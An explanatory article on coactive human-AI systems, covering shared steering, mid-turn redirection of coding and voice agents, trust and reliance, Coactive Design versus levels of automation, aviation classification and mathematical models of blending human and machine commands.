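# Coactive human-AI systems: design principles, trust, responsibility and the evidence on failure

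## What makes a human-AI system coactive

In a coactive system, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, and each changes what the other does. One example is a driver and a lane-keeping program that both turn the steering wheel. Another is a paralysed person using a brain interface whose decoder (the software that turns neural signals into cursor movements) keeps learning as the user learns. A third is a programmer who redirects an AI agent while it is still editing files. Researchers study how to design these systems, whether the pair does better than either would alone, how such pairs fail, and who is responsible for harm that both helped cause.

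The word "coactive" comes from robotics, where Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) chose it in *Coactive Design* to convey the "reciprocal and mutually constraining nature of actions" in close teamwork. Each party influences the other, and what each does narrows what the other can sensibly do next. An earlier *Coactive Design* paper by Johnson and colleagues borrows an example from the linguist Herbert Clark, who compared playing a piece of music solo with playing it in a duet. The music is the same, but the duet player has to fit every phrase to the other player's.

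The idea of joint activity also comes from Clark. In a joint activity, each party's actions depend on the other's over a sustained sequence. Their interdependence consists of the relationships they use to manage what they must, or usefully can, rely on each other for. To keep the activity going, each party has to be able to see, anticipate and redirect the other, which Johnson and colleagues call observability, predictability and directability.

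### Where the boundary runs

Three familiar arrangements fall outside the definition. One is advice given in turns, as when someone asks a phone whether it will rain and the phone answers. Van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction*, call this intermittent interaction, in which the user gives an explicit cue, the system replies in a set format, and the two exchange nothing until the next cue.

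An operator supervising an autonomous drone sets its waypoints and watches it fly them. They can step in, but the flight doesn't depend on the operator unless something goes wrong. With full handover, the person no longer watches the machine continuously. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) gives the example of a washing machine. A person turns it on or off and occasionally checks that it still works.

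Van Berkel and colleagues contrast intermittent interaction with continuous interaction, in which the system receives an unbroken stream of input and can respond at any point. In their example, colonoscopy, the physician moves the endoscope while software scans the video for polyps and marks what it finds. The physician can act on a mark or ignore it. This is coactive, but only barely, because the software can affect the procedure only through what the physician sees and does. A spam filter also runs continuously, but it isn't coactive because nobody adjusts what they are doing from moment to moment in response to it.

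Two-way influence alone does not separate coactive systems from ordinary chatbot conversations. *Socioduality* (Çögenli, 2026) proposes a minimal test for such influence: a first move by one party, a reply formed in relation to that move, and a next move by the first party that the reply helped to form. A chatbot conversation can pass this test, but the person and the chatbot take turns instead of acting at the same time. This matters because a person who receives advice in turns can read, check and reject it before anything happens. When the two act at once, the machine's contribution has often changed the situation by the time the person has judged it. The boundary blurs as turns get shorter, and Johnson and colleagues set no rule about timing.

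### One bend in the road

Lane-keeping assistance is a physical example of this two-way influence. A camera finds the lane markings, a program works out where the car should be, and a motor applies torque to the steering while the driver holds the wheel. Abbink and colleagues use the term haptic shared control for the general arrangement, in which both parties exert forces on one control whose position steers the vehicle. Suppose a car with such a system enters a left-hand bend. The timings below are illustrative, but the forces and distances come from tests.

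At the start the road is straight and the markings are clear. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* that cars in such conditions stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. The driver feels only small corrections and relaxes their grip.

One second in, the bend begins and the driver steers slightly towards the inside, as skilled drivers in the recordings tended to do. The program's target is the middle of the lane, so the motor pushes back. The driver can stay relaxed and let the wheel move, resist the push, or actively give way to it. Each response changes the wheel angle, which changes the car's path. In the test system of *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), the gap between that path and the target path sets the next torque.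 Each push from the motor therefore affects the driver's response, which in turn affects the next push.

The same experiment capped the guidance torque at 5 newton-metres, although the motor could deliver 70, so that a driver could overrule it by pushing harder. The United Nations steering rules published on EUR-Lex describe the same principle for road cars, where a driver may override any steering assistance at any time by deliberate action. Overriding the guidance has a drawback, however, as *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) notes that clashing torques can feel intrusive.

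Suppose the driver gives way. By the third second the bend has tightened and the car is running wide. Wang and colleagues recorded a Hyundai Ioniq 5 that drifted 1.2 metres to the right on a sharp left-hand curve. They suspect that safety limits on torque or on how fast the system may turn the wheel kept it from steering hard enough. If they are right, the kind of limit that lets the driver overrule the motor at the start of a bend also lets the car drift in the middle of it. The driver sees the right-hand line approaching and pulls left, adding the force that the motor can't supply. The motor's torque falls as the car returns towards the centre. Or the system may have disengaged, leaving the driver to steer alone, perhaps without noticing.

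### Redirecting software while it works

The same structure has spread to software that acts through text and speech. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers building on its coding agent, gives an example. A programmer asks the agent to rewrite a login module using sessions, then, while the agent is working, sends a message telling it to use tokens instead. In the default mode, the message waits until the agent has finished its turn. In "steering" mode, the software inserts the message before the next call to the language model, so the agent changes its approach partway through the turn. If the agent has already started an operation, such as running a command, that operation finishes first.

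During this delay, the agent can keep acting on the old instruction. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the equivalent guide for its GPT-6 models, warns that a redirection doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel tools that are already running. A message marked "accepted" has only been queued. A driver who turns a steering wheel feels the result at once, but a programmer may have to read on to find out whether the correction arrived in time, and then clean up what the agent did in the meantime.

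The agent also influences the person, and can change what they ask for as well as prompt them to fix errors. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand. They realised they had a preference only when they saw the agent's intermediate steps, and then stepped in to state it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) sorts such mid-task messages into additions (which supply something missing), revisions (which correct a mistake) and retractions (which drop a requirement).

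*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects. In the sessions that used Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. So most steering of coding agents still happens in turns, and the user and agent only occasionally work at the same time. The developers had all volunteered to log their sessions, and a language model sorted the complaints, so the exact shares may not carry over to other users.

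Older voice models waited for silence before replying, and a pause for thought or a passing noise could trigger a reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a model that listens while it speaks and selects many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on another program. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT in July 2026 and to developers that September.

When the user and the model can talk at the same time, the model has to work out what each sound from the user means. "Mhm" usually means carry on, while "and we need a microphone" means stop and deal with this. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking* (2026) therefore scores the two cases separately. A good model stops quickly after an interruption and takes up the new point, but continues after a listening signal. *DuplexAct* (2026) adds finer cases. The model should switch to simpler wording but keep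 talking after a doubtful "hmm?", and carry on unchanged when the user speaks to someone else in the room. It may also need to interrupt a user who is struggling.

Giving people a way to influence a system doesn't guarantee that they will use it. *Steering While It Speaks* (2026) reports on one user who for four weeks could change a spoken morning briefing as it played, with commands for a higher-level version, a more detailed one or a repeat. Every command given during playback worked, but after the first week the user almost stopped giving them. With only one user, it's impossible to tell whether the briefing had become good enough or the user had forgotten the controls. However, in two of the four weekly notes the user asked to see what level the briefing was at and what a command would do to it, which hints that the controls had been forgotten.

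### Three timescales

In the wheel and voice model examples, the parties influence each other within an action, responding in seconds or less. In the toothpaste case, the influence occurs within a session, as a person's goals and an agent's plan shift together over minutes or hours. Influence also occurs over months, as people change their habits and skills and the machine changes through its developers' work or its own learning.

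Claude Code gives some evidence of the slow kind. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, reports a 2026 Anthropic study which found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, from Digital Watch, adds that experienced users interrupt more often, though The Decoder's account makes that increase sound slight. Either way, it looks as if people shift from approving each step to watching and interrupting. But the product was improving over the same period and experienced users set it harder tasks, so this isn't a clean measure of human adaptation.

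Effects on different timescales can conflict. Assistance may help a driver hold the lane better today but leave them less practised in two years. Abbink and colleagues found ample evidence for short-term gains from haptic shared control, but little on trust, dependence or skill retention over long use. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, sketch a factory aisle where effects on several timescales occur together. During a shift, a robot learns to give more room to a technician who cuts corners. Over several shifts, it learns an operator's preferred pace from the times the operator waves it aside. Over months, the workers learn where the robots yield and begin to depend on them doing so.

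### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Much of the evidence on coactive systems concerns whether people rely on the machine too much or too little. Reliance means acting on the machine's output, and it is easily confused with trust, which is an attitude towards the machine. A tired driver may leave lane-keeping on despite distrusting it, and a driver who trusts it may still switch it off on a road that is fun to drive. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what someone will do at the wheel.

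Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do in the case at hand. A machine's ability varies with the setting. The cars that kept within 0.2 metres of the centre on clear, gentle roads are less dependable elsewhere. On a pale road with white markings, Wang and colleagues recorded a car swinging 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a truck passed on the left. A well-calibrated driver would trust the system in the first setting and hold the wheel firmly in the second. A driver with one fixed level of trust, even one that was reasonable on average, would trust the system too little in the first setting and too much in the second.

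Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output or action that the person should have rejected. The driver who lets the car run wide in the bend is over-relying. The opposite error, disuse, is leaving help unused when it would have been useful.

Automation bias is one way people come to over-rely on machines. A person follows the machine's cue instead of looking for evidence themselves, and so either misses an event the machine didn't flag or acts on wrong advice. For example, a physician who examines only the tissue the software has marked would miss an unmarked polyp. Most experiments on automation bias have used this kind of advice.

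A complacent person monitors a machine less than its reliability warrants, so low vigilance alone doesn't prove complacency. Moghaddam and Alipour describe an operator who no longer glances up at an approaching robot. That operator may be complacent or may simply be used to a dependable machine, and the two look alike until the robot does something unusual. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic, which promotes an alternative to manual review in the post, takes the figure as a sign that review can become habitual, but grants that most of the requests are probably safe. Data on how often users approve harmful requests would settle the question.

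Mode confusion is a false belief about what the machine is currently controlling or about to do. The driver in the bend who hasn't noticed that the system has disengaged is mode-confused. Someone can have perfectly calibrated trust in a system and still be mode-confused, because they are wrong about whether it is on rather than how good it is. *OpenLKA* (2025), which presents 389 hours of driving data from 62 car models, notes that drivers remain uncertain about when lane-keeping systems will intervene or give up control.

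### A scattered literature

Several fields study this subject under different names. Engineers who work on steering and robot arms write about shared control, aviation and defence researchers about human-autonomy teaming, and people who build brain interfaces about co-adaptation. Usage is inconsistent even within one area. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, point out that "co" sometimes means "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual", and that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. A reader who searches for only one of these terms will miss much of the relevant work.

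Few studies, whatever term they use, follow both the person and the AI as they change. Moghaddam and Alipour started from 124 candidate works on adaptive human-AI collaboration and selected 50 for close reading. In 23 of them neither side adapted, because each person met the system only once. The AI adapted to the person in 8, and the person adapted to the AI in 12. Only 7 studied mutual adaptation, and only 11 observed more than one episode of interaction. Moghaddam and Alipour conclude that mutual adaptation and the loss of skill develop over time, so a single encounter can't reveal them.

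Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of mechanisms and didn't try to sample the whole literature, so 7 in 50 is not an estimate of the field's true share. Kumar and colleagues, who searched specifically for co-learning and co-adaptation and screened for two-way studies, classed about 84% of their papers as two-way. Research on mutual adaptation does exist, but most research on people working with AI doesn't seem to draw on it.

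There are several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Laboratory experiments can show that a design feature causes a change in behaviour, because researchers assign people to conditions at random, but sessions are short and any danger is simulated. Records of systems in everyday use cover long periods and real stakes, but they don't establish causes. For example, Baumann and colleagues found that more of the agent's code survived when the agent wrote nearly all of it (65%) than when person and agent shared the writing (56%), and they note that this could mean better-targeted code or laxer checking. Accident investigations can reconstruct who did what, second by second, and can reveal confusion that would not appear in a usage log. But because they begin with a failure, they can't show how often the same behaviour ends well. Studies of blame show whom people hold responsible, and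 court cases show whom the law holds responsible, which may be someone who had very little control over what the machine did.

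## Design theory: managing dependence between person and machine

Coactive Design is a method for working out what a person and a machine will need from each other when they share a task. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), Delft University of Technology and elsewhere introduced it around 2011, and Johnson and colleagues set it out as a step-by-step procedure in 2014. Robot designers usually broke a job into tasks and assigned each one to the person or the robot, but this doesn't settle how each will know what the other is doing or what happens if one of them gets stuck.

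### Capacity and dependence

The method starts from capacity, which means everything a party needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities, and resources such as time and energy. A party that lacks any required capacity is dependent. For example, a robot that can plan a route, open the refrigerator and recognise the right can of soda may fetch it independently with a full battery, but become dependent when the battery is nearly empty.

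Interdependence begins when the parties set up a relationship to deal with the gap. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a guide dog leading a blind person. The dog doesn't know where the person wants to go, so the person has to direct it, a need that didn't exist before they set out together. Any remedy can create further needs like this, and a designer who checks only the original gap will miss them.

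Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity can't go ahead without help. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs a partner for anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning a person or machine could manage alone but would work faster or more reliably with help. Someone who calls out "watch your step" is meeting a soft dependency. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones, though they give no measurements. Soft dependencies are easy to overlook because a list of things the machine can't do won't include them.

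### Requirements that run both ways

Both kinds of dependency require observability, predictability and directability, and each requirement applies to both parties. When a programmer and a coding agent work on the same files, observability requires the agent to show which file it is changing and the programmer to understand what it shows. The agent also has to detect when the programmer edits the same file. Predictability means, for example, that the programmer can plan around an agent that always asks before deleting anything, and the agent's plans should likewise allow for what the programmer is likely to do next. Directability includes the programmer's commands and also the agent's warnings that a change will break something, since a warning can alter what the programmer does.

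Earlier work had mostly looked at dependence in one direction. In a 2001 thesis on remotely driven robots, the roboticist Terrence Fong let the robot ask a person for help with seeing or deciding, with questions such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" Fong's model did not include the robot giving the person such help. Johnson and colleagues added that, so that a designer considers what each party needs from the other even when their abilities are very different.

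The aim is to provide enough of each property to support the relationships the designer has chosen. More isn't always better. For example, a screen that shows every sensor reading makes the robot's state visible, but the one reading that matters may be hard to find.

### The interdependence analysis table

The designer fills in an interdependence analysis table to find out which relationships are possible. Johnson and colleagues demonstrate it on Fong's robot, which could steer around obstacles but couldn't always determine whether one was passable. For instance, tall grass and a low wall can produce similar readings from a range sensor, but the robot can drive through only the grass.

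The designer first splits the job into smaller tasks. Driving to a destination includes avoiding obstacles, for example, so avoiding obstacles becomes a row in a table. The designer then lists the capacities each task requires. Avoiding an obstacle requires detecting it, judging whether it is passable and steering accordingly.

The designer then lists who could perform the task and who could support the performer. In this case the robot drives and the person supports it. A second set of columns could cover the reverse, with the person driving and the robot helping. The designer gives each party a colour for each capacity, and the colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

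| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity | Can't help |

The robot is rated yellow for judging whether the obstacle is passable. The person is rated yellow as a supporter because their judgement would make the robot's more reliable. This combination is a soft dependency, which the designer may choose to support or leave alone. If the person had been rated red, the designer could have improved the judgement only by improving the robot.

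If the designer chooses to support the robot's reliance on a person to judge obstacles, the system must meet three requirements. The person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), their answer must change what the robot does (directability), and they must be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds (predictability). Fong met all three with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

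The last step is to check how the chosen solution affects everything else. Fong's robot made the decision itself if the person didn't answer in time. That kept the robot from waiting forever, but it also meant that a person who looked at the screen late had to be able to tell that the robot had already gone ahead. The designer would have to add this new need to the table.

The colours reflect a judgement made at one point in development, and the IHMC team found that the table had to change along with the design. Keeping it accurate is harder with a machine that learns, or with a language model that handles one codebase well and the next badly, because no single colour stays accurate for long. Formal models of adaptation deal with that kind of change more directly.

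### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The best-known use of the method was in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris, connect a hose to a spigot and turn on the valve, and get into a car, drive it and get out. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt.

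DARPA limited the data that teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots autonomous. The IHMC team, which included developers of Coactive Design, accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. The team scored 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34.

Johnson and colleagues describe how the table guided their choices. With a half-second delay, an operator can do little to help a robot keep its balance, so the team put a lot of work into a reliable walking program. Recognising the hose was easy for a person and hard for the robot, so the team left it to the operator, who dragged a virtual hose into place on the screen to show the robot where the real one was. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the robot's hand reliably, so the team let both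 try.

The team also wanted to automate grasping and lifting the hose. At first they recorded a successful sequence of actions as a script and played it back, but the playback failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the script had taken away the operator's chance to check it. Next they let the operator step through the script and see each action before it happened. This worked better, but any error still meant abandoning the script and recording a new one. In the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

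The operator used about 50 of these scripts in the five hose runs, and half of them ran without intervention. On average the operator paused scripts nine times per run to check progress and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time by trying again or using a different approach. For 99% of arm commands the operator dragged a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the position. For the other 1%, the operator had to use fallback controls to move individual joints. Without those controls, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

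This is good evidence that an operator who can see and change what a robot is about to do can rescue it from failures, but much weaker evidence for the method. The teams had different programmers, operators and software, any of which might explain a 13-point lead. Steadier walking probably isn't the whole explanation, because IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. No comparable team built the same robot software without the table, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. A proper test would give many teams the same robot and deadline, and choose at random which of them used the method.

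The three versions of the script come closer to a controlled comparison, because the same team tried them on the same task. But the team reported no failure counts for the first two versions, and it had more practice by the time it built the third.

### The dispute over levels of automation

The main alternative to this approach is to choose a level of automation. The idea goes back to a 1978 study of underwater robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who listed ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

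Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer could set separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Polyp-detection software for colonoscopy, for example, would have a high level of automation for analysis and none for moving the endoscope. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested different levels in a control task, in the hope that intermediate ones would keep operators involved and aware of what the system was doing.

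Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argued that levels of automation are a poor basis for designing teams, partly because they don't form a reliable order. Listing options may carry more influence than choosing one if the computer filters the list and the person has no other way to find out what the options are. The levels also describe the work as a sequence when much of it happens at once. At one level, the computer tells the person what it will do "in plenty of time to stop it". The person therefore has to monitor the computer while it works, yet the diagram for that level shows no way for them to stop it.

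They also objected that a level gives a designer little idea of what to build. If a computer that used to wait for a request before choosing an option now chooses by itself, it moves up the scale. An interdependence analysis would show that the person has lost a chance to direct the computer and may no longer see the options it rejected. Sheridan and Verplank had meant their table to describe a single decision, but other researchers applied it to whole systems. Sheridan later wrote that "the level descriptions as published have been taken more seriously than were expected".

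David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on levels of automation for decades, defended them in a 2018 journal article. Jamieson and Skraaning summarise his defence and reply to it in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Kaber granted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he found levels useful and didn't want to discard them before there was something better. SAE, an engineering body, had recently adopted levels for automated driving, which suggested that practitioners also found them useful. Kaber proposed describing each level in more detail, including how people respond to it.

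Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help the concept of levels of automation, which had predicted so poorly for so long, and thought that waiting for a replacement made it harder to find one. They also pointed to several airlines that had trained pilots on a fixed hierarchy of levels, then found that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a hierarchy. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. SAE's scheme for driving leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves.

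Some data support the use of levels of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation went with better performance and less workload while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If it holds generally, a designer can predict this trade-off from the degree of automation before building anything.

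Researchers disagree about whether, outside the laboratory, more automation improves routine performance but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures. Only four of the 18 studies behind this claim used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning found that routine performance rose with automation in one of those four, fell in another and showed no relationship in the other two. They then ran their own study with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. More automated procedures didn't make the operators worse at handling failures, and seemed to improve their awareness of the situation.

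Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a fair test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the software guiding the operators kept working, but the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. The awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, as the effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex workplaces is still ambiguous. That seems right, since four studies with mixed results and one disputed study aren't enough to establish the effect there or rule it out.

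Even if the lumberjack effect turns out to be general, a designer could infer from it that a highly automated system needs a better plan for failure, but not which display or command is missing. The interdependence table is meant to identify what is missing, though it has no comparable set of experiments behind it. The two approaches can therefore be used at different stages. Kaber (2019) proposed roughly this in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, with designers using levels of automation to compare broad concepts early on, then coactive design to work out the details and test prototypes. Sheridan was less hopeful about these methods and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error" (quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework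 in automated vehicles*).

Levels have returned in work on AI agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five, and argues that developers can choose how autonomous an agent should be whatever its abilities. Each level is named for the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. This answers part of the 2011 criticism, because each level now describes the person's role. The levels still don't specify what a collaborator needs to see or how quickly a correction has to take effect.

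### Teammate or tool

Coactive Design treats the machine as a teammate, which Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for work on user interfaces, considers a mistake. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that computers aren't people and that designers who think of them as partners end up imitating human abilities instead of using what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or sensing things that people can't. Calling a machine a teammate also blurs responsibility, because a machine can't share the blame for a failure as a teammate can. Shneiderman prefers to describe computers as powerful tools that people control.

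Shneiderman doesn't want less automation, however. He argues that a machine can be highly automated while its user keeps a high degree of control. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings. A single scale from manual to automatic can't represent this combination, so Shneiderman and the developers of Coactive Design largely agree about levels of automation.

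The developers can reply that a good teammate, in their sense, must be observable, predictable and directable, as a good tool should be, but need not resemble a person. Their robot supports this reply. The features that helped most in the competition were a virtual hose and a virtual arm that the operator dragged around a screen. Both are examples of direct manipulation, an interface style that Shneiderman named and promoted in the 1980s.

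But the disagreement is only partly about words. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2011 that participants in joint activity share an obligation to coordinate and give up some of their autonomy for the group's goals. A person can have that obligation to a colleague, but it's hard to see how a robot could have any obligations, and a designer who takes the language literally might build a machine that people have to adjust to. When a driver and a motor share control of a steering wheel, for example, a designer who thinks of the machine as a tool would make sure the driver can always overpower the motor. A designer who thinks of it as a teammate might let the motor resist longer when the driver seems to be making a mistake. That could prevent some crashes and cause others, and the designer can't work out how many of each from either metaphor.

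Thinking of a machine as a teammate may also affect how carefully people check its work. The robotics competition didn't test this, because nobody varied what the operators believed about the robot. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome teamwork as one idea among several, but warn that relying on it alone would narrow designers' choices, just as levels of automation did.

### Cooperation and collaboration in aviation

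Aviation has taken up both approaches. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European research project, applies observability, predictability and directability to AI assistants and calls for designers to consider coordination as early as possible. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels, but one of its distinctions depends on how the person and the machine work together.

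EASA (2026) describes three levels in Proposed Issue 03, the latest text of its concept paper on AI. Level 1 is assistance to a person, Level 2 is "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person may be at a distance or absent. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists cooperation as Level 2A and collaboration as Level 2B.

The new text builds on Issue 02 of the EASA paper, which distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps the person achieve the person's goal, following a division of tasks fixed in advance. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go. They therefore need to communicate and share an understanding of the situation.

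If a flight crew had to divert to another airport, a cooperative system might rank the airports within reach and load the route the crew picks. A collaborative one might propose an airport, revise the plan when the captain objects to the crosswind, and offer to handle the radio while the crew deals with a failing engine. The collaborative system would need to track what the crew was doing, and the crew would need to know at every moment which jobs the system had taken over.

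EASA's distinction doesn't match the definition of a coactive system. A shared steering wheel would probably count as cooperation under EASA's criteria, because the motor always does the same job in service of the driver's goal. Yet driver and motor influence each other continuously, so a system can be tightly coactive even if the division of work never changes.

The classification is starting to shape regulation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the agency's plan for new rules based on Issue 02. The first proposal covers Level 1 assistance and Level 2 teaming, and a second, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards those more specific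 requirements while companies demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne.

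## Mathematical models of mutual influence

An interdependence table can show that a driver and a steering motor each need a way to influence the other, but not where the car will go when both steer at once. Mathematical models are attempts to predict that. The simplest is a rule for combining the two commands. More elaborate models estimate what the person wants, allow for the person changing their mind, or treat the person and the machine as players in a game.

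### Blending two commands

Arbitration is the rule that turns the person's input and the machine's input into one action. The usual rule is a weighted average:

u = a·u_machine + (1 − a)·u_human

Here u is the command that reaches the motors and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the person has full control, and at a = 1 the machine does.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that this formula covers many seemingly different methods. A wheelchair that pushes away from obstacles with a fixed strength uses a blend with constant a. A robot arm that takes over once it is close to an object uses a blend in which a jumps from 0 to 1.

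One proposal is to make the robot's level of help, a, depend on how confident the robot is about what the person wants. A simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, a robot hand 10 centimetres from a bottle has a confidence of 0.75. The designer still has to decide how much help a given confidence justifies, from a timid robot that helps little even when it is confident to an aggressive one that helps a lot even when it is unsure.

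Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people guide a robot arm towards one of two objects. Aggressive help was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions were split on easy ones. The researchers think this explains why users preferred autonomy in one earlier study and manual control in another, since the tasks differed in difficulty. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded that the right amount of help also depends on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

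Blending can fail when the person and the machine choose different good ways to do the same thing. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar, and the person steers 10 degrees left while the machine steers 10 degrees right. Either turn would avoid the pillar, but with equal weights (a = 0.5) they average to zero and the wheelchair hits it.

Changing the weight a doesn't help much. If the wheelchair has to turn at least 8 degrees to clear the pillar, every value of a between 0.1 and 0.9 causes a collision. The weights that avoid a collision give almost all the control to one party.

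Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with blending, the user can always move the robot out of its current position unless the robot always applies exactly the force needed to cancel their input. The proof doesn't rule out collisions, since a moving wheelchair can hit a pillar without ever getting stuck.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proved more generally that blending is the best compromise if the person and the machine each have only one plausible plan, with some random variation around it. If either has several plausible plans, blending is in general not the best choice for the combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person.

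Trautman's alternative keeps all the machine's safe routes and weights each by how well it agrees with what the person seems to be doing. Suppose the machine slightly prefers going right, and gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4. It multiplies each weight by exp(−difference²/200), where the difference is the angle in degrees between the route and the person's steering. The right-hand route differs by 20 degrees, so its weight falls to about 0.08. The left-hand route matches the person's steering and keeps its weight of 0.4. The wheelchair therefore goes left, which is safe and what the person wanted.

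The simpler fix of blending commands but ignoring any human command that looks unsafe can backfire. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives an example in which a robot waits in a hallway behind a crowd. Its operator hears that a lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to move, and tells the robot to go straight ahead. Without that information, the robot treats the command as unsafe and edges along the wall, where people walking to the lift block it. A machine that had kept the route through the crowd as an unlikely option could have chosen it in response to the operator's command.

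Trautman also imagines a driver who looks up from a phone, panics and jerks the wheel. The proposed system would ignore the driver, because none of its safe routes cross into oncoming traffic. This is good if the system's model of the road is correct, but the system would also ignore a driver who had seen something it had missed. Its decisions are guaranteed to be optimal only relative to its own probabilities, and nobody knows the true ones in advance. The 2015 paper reports no experiments. Blending has remained a common starting point, according to the review of shared control in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025).

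### Working out what the person wants

To help someone reach a goal, the machine usually has to work out what the goal is. It could guess the nearest object, but Dragan and Srinivasa point out that this ignores where the person started. They assume instead that people take fairly efficient paths, so a goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the person's path would be:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) · exp(−extra cost)

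The extra cost is the cost of the path so far plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. Suppose a hand has moved 8 units and is now 6 units from a cup and 8 from a jug, which were 10 and 15 units away at the start. Going on to the cup would make the total path 14 units, a detour of 4, while going on to the jug would make it 16, a detour of 1. If cost equals distance and both goals were equally likely at first, the probability that the person wants the jug is about 95%, even though the cup is nearer.

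The machine then has to decide what to do while it is still unsure. Many systems wait until one goal is very likely and then help with that one. Shervin Javdani and colleagues had the robot help earlier, by choosing the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across all the goals:

best action = the one that minimises Σ P(goal) · (cost still to go for that goal)

For example, suppose moving forward would leave the hand 8 units from either of two cups, while moving left would leave it 7 units from the left cup and 11 from the right. If the person is equally likely to want either cup, the expected distance to the wanted cup is 8 after moving forward and 9 after moving left. The robot therefore moves forward, which helps whichever cup the person wants. It moves left only if the person is more than 75% likely to want the left cup.

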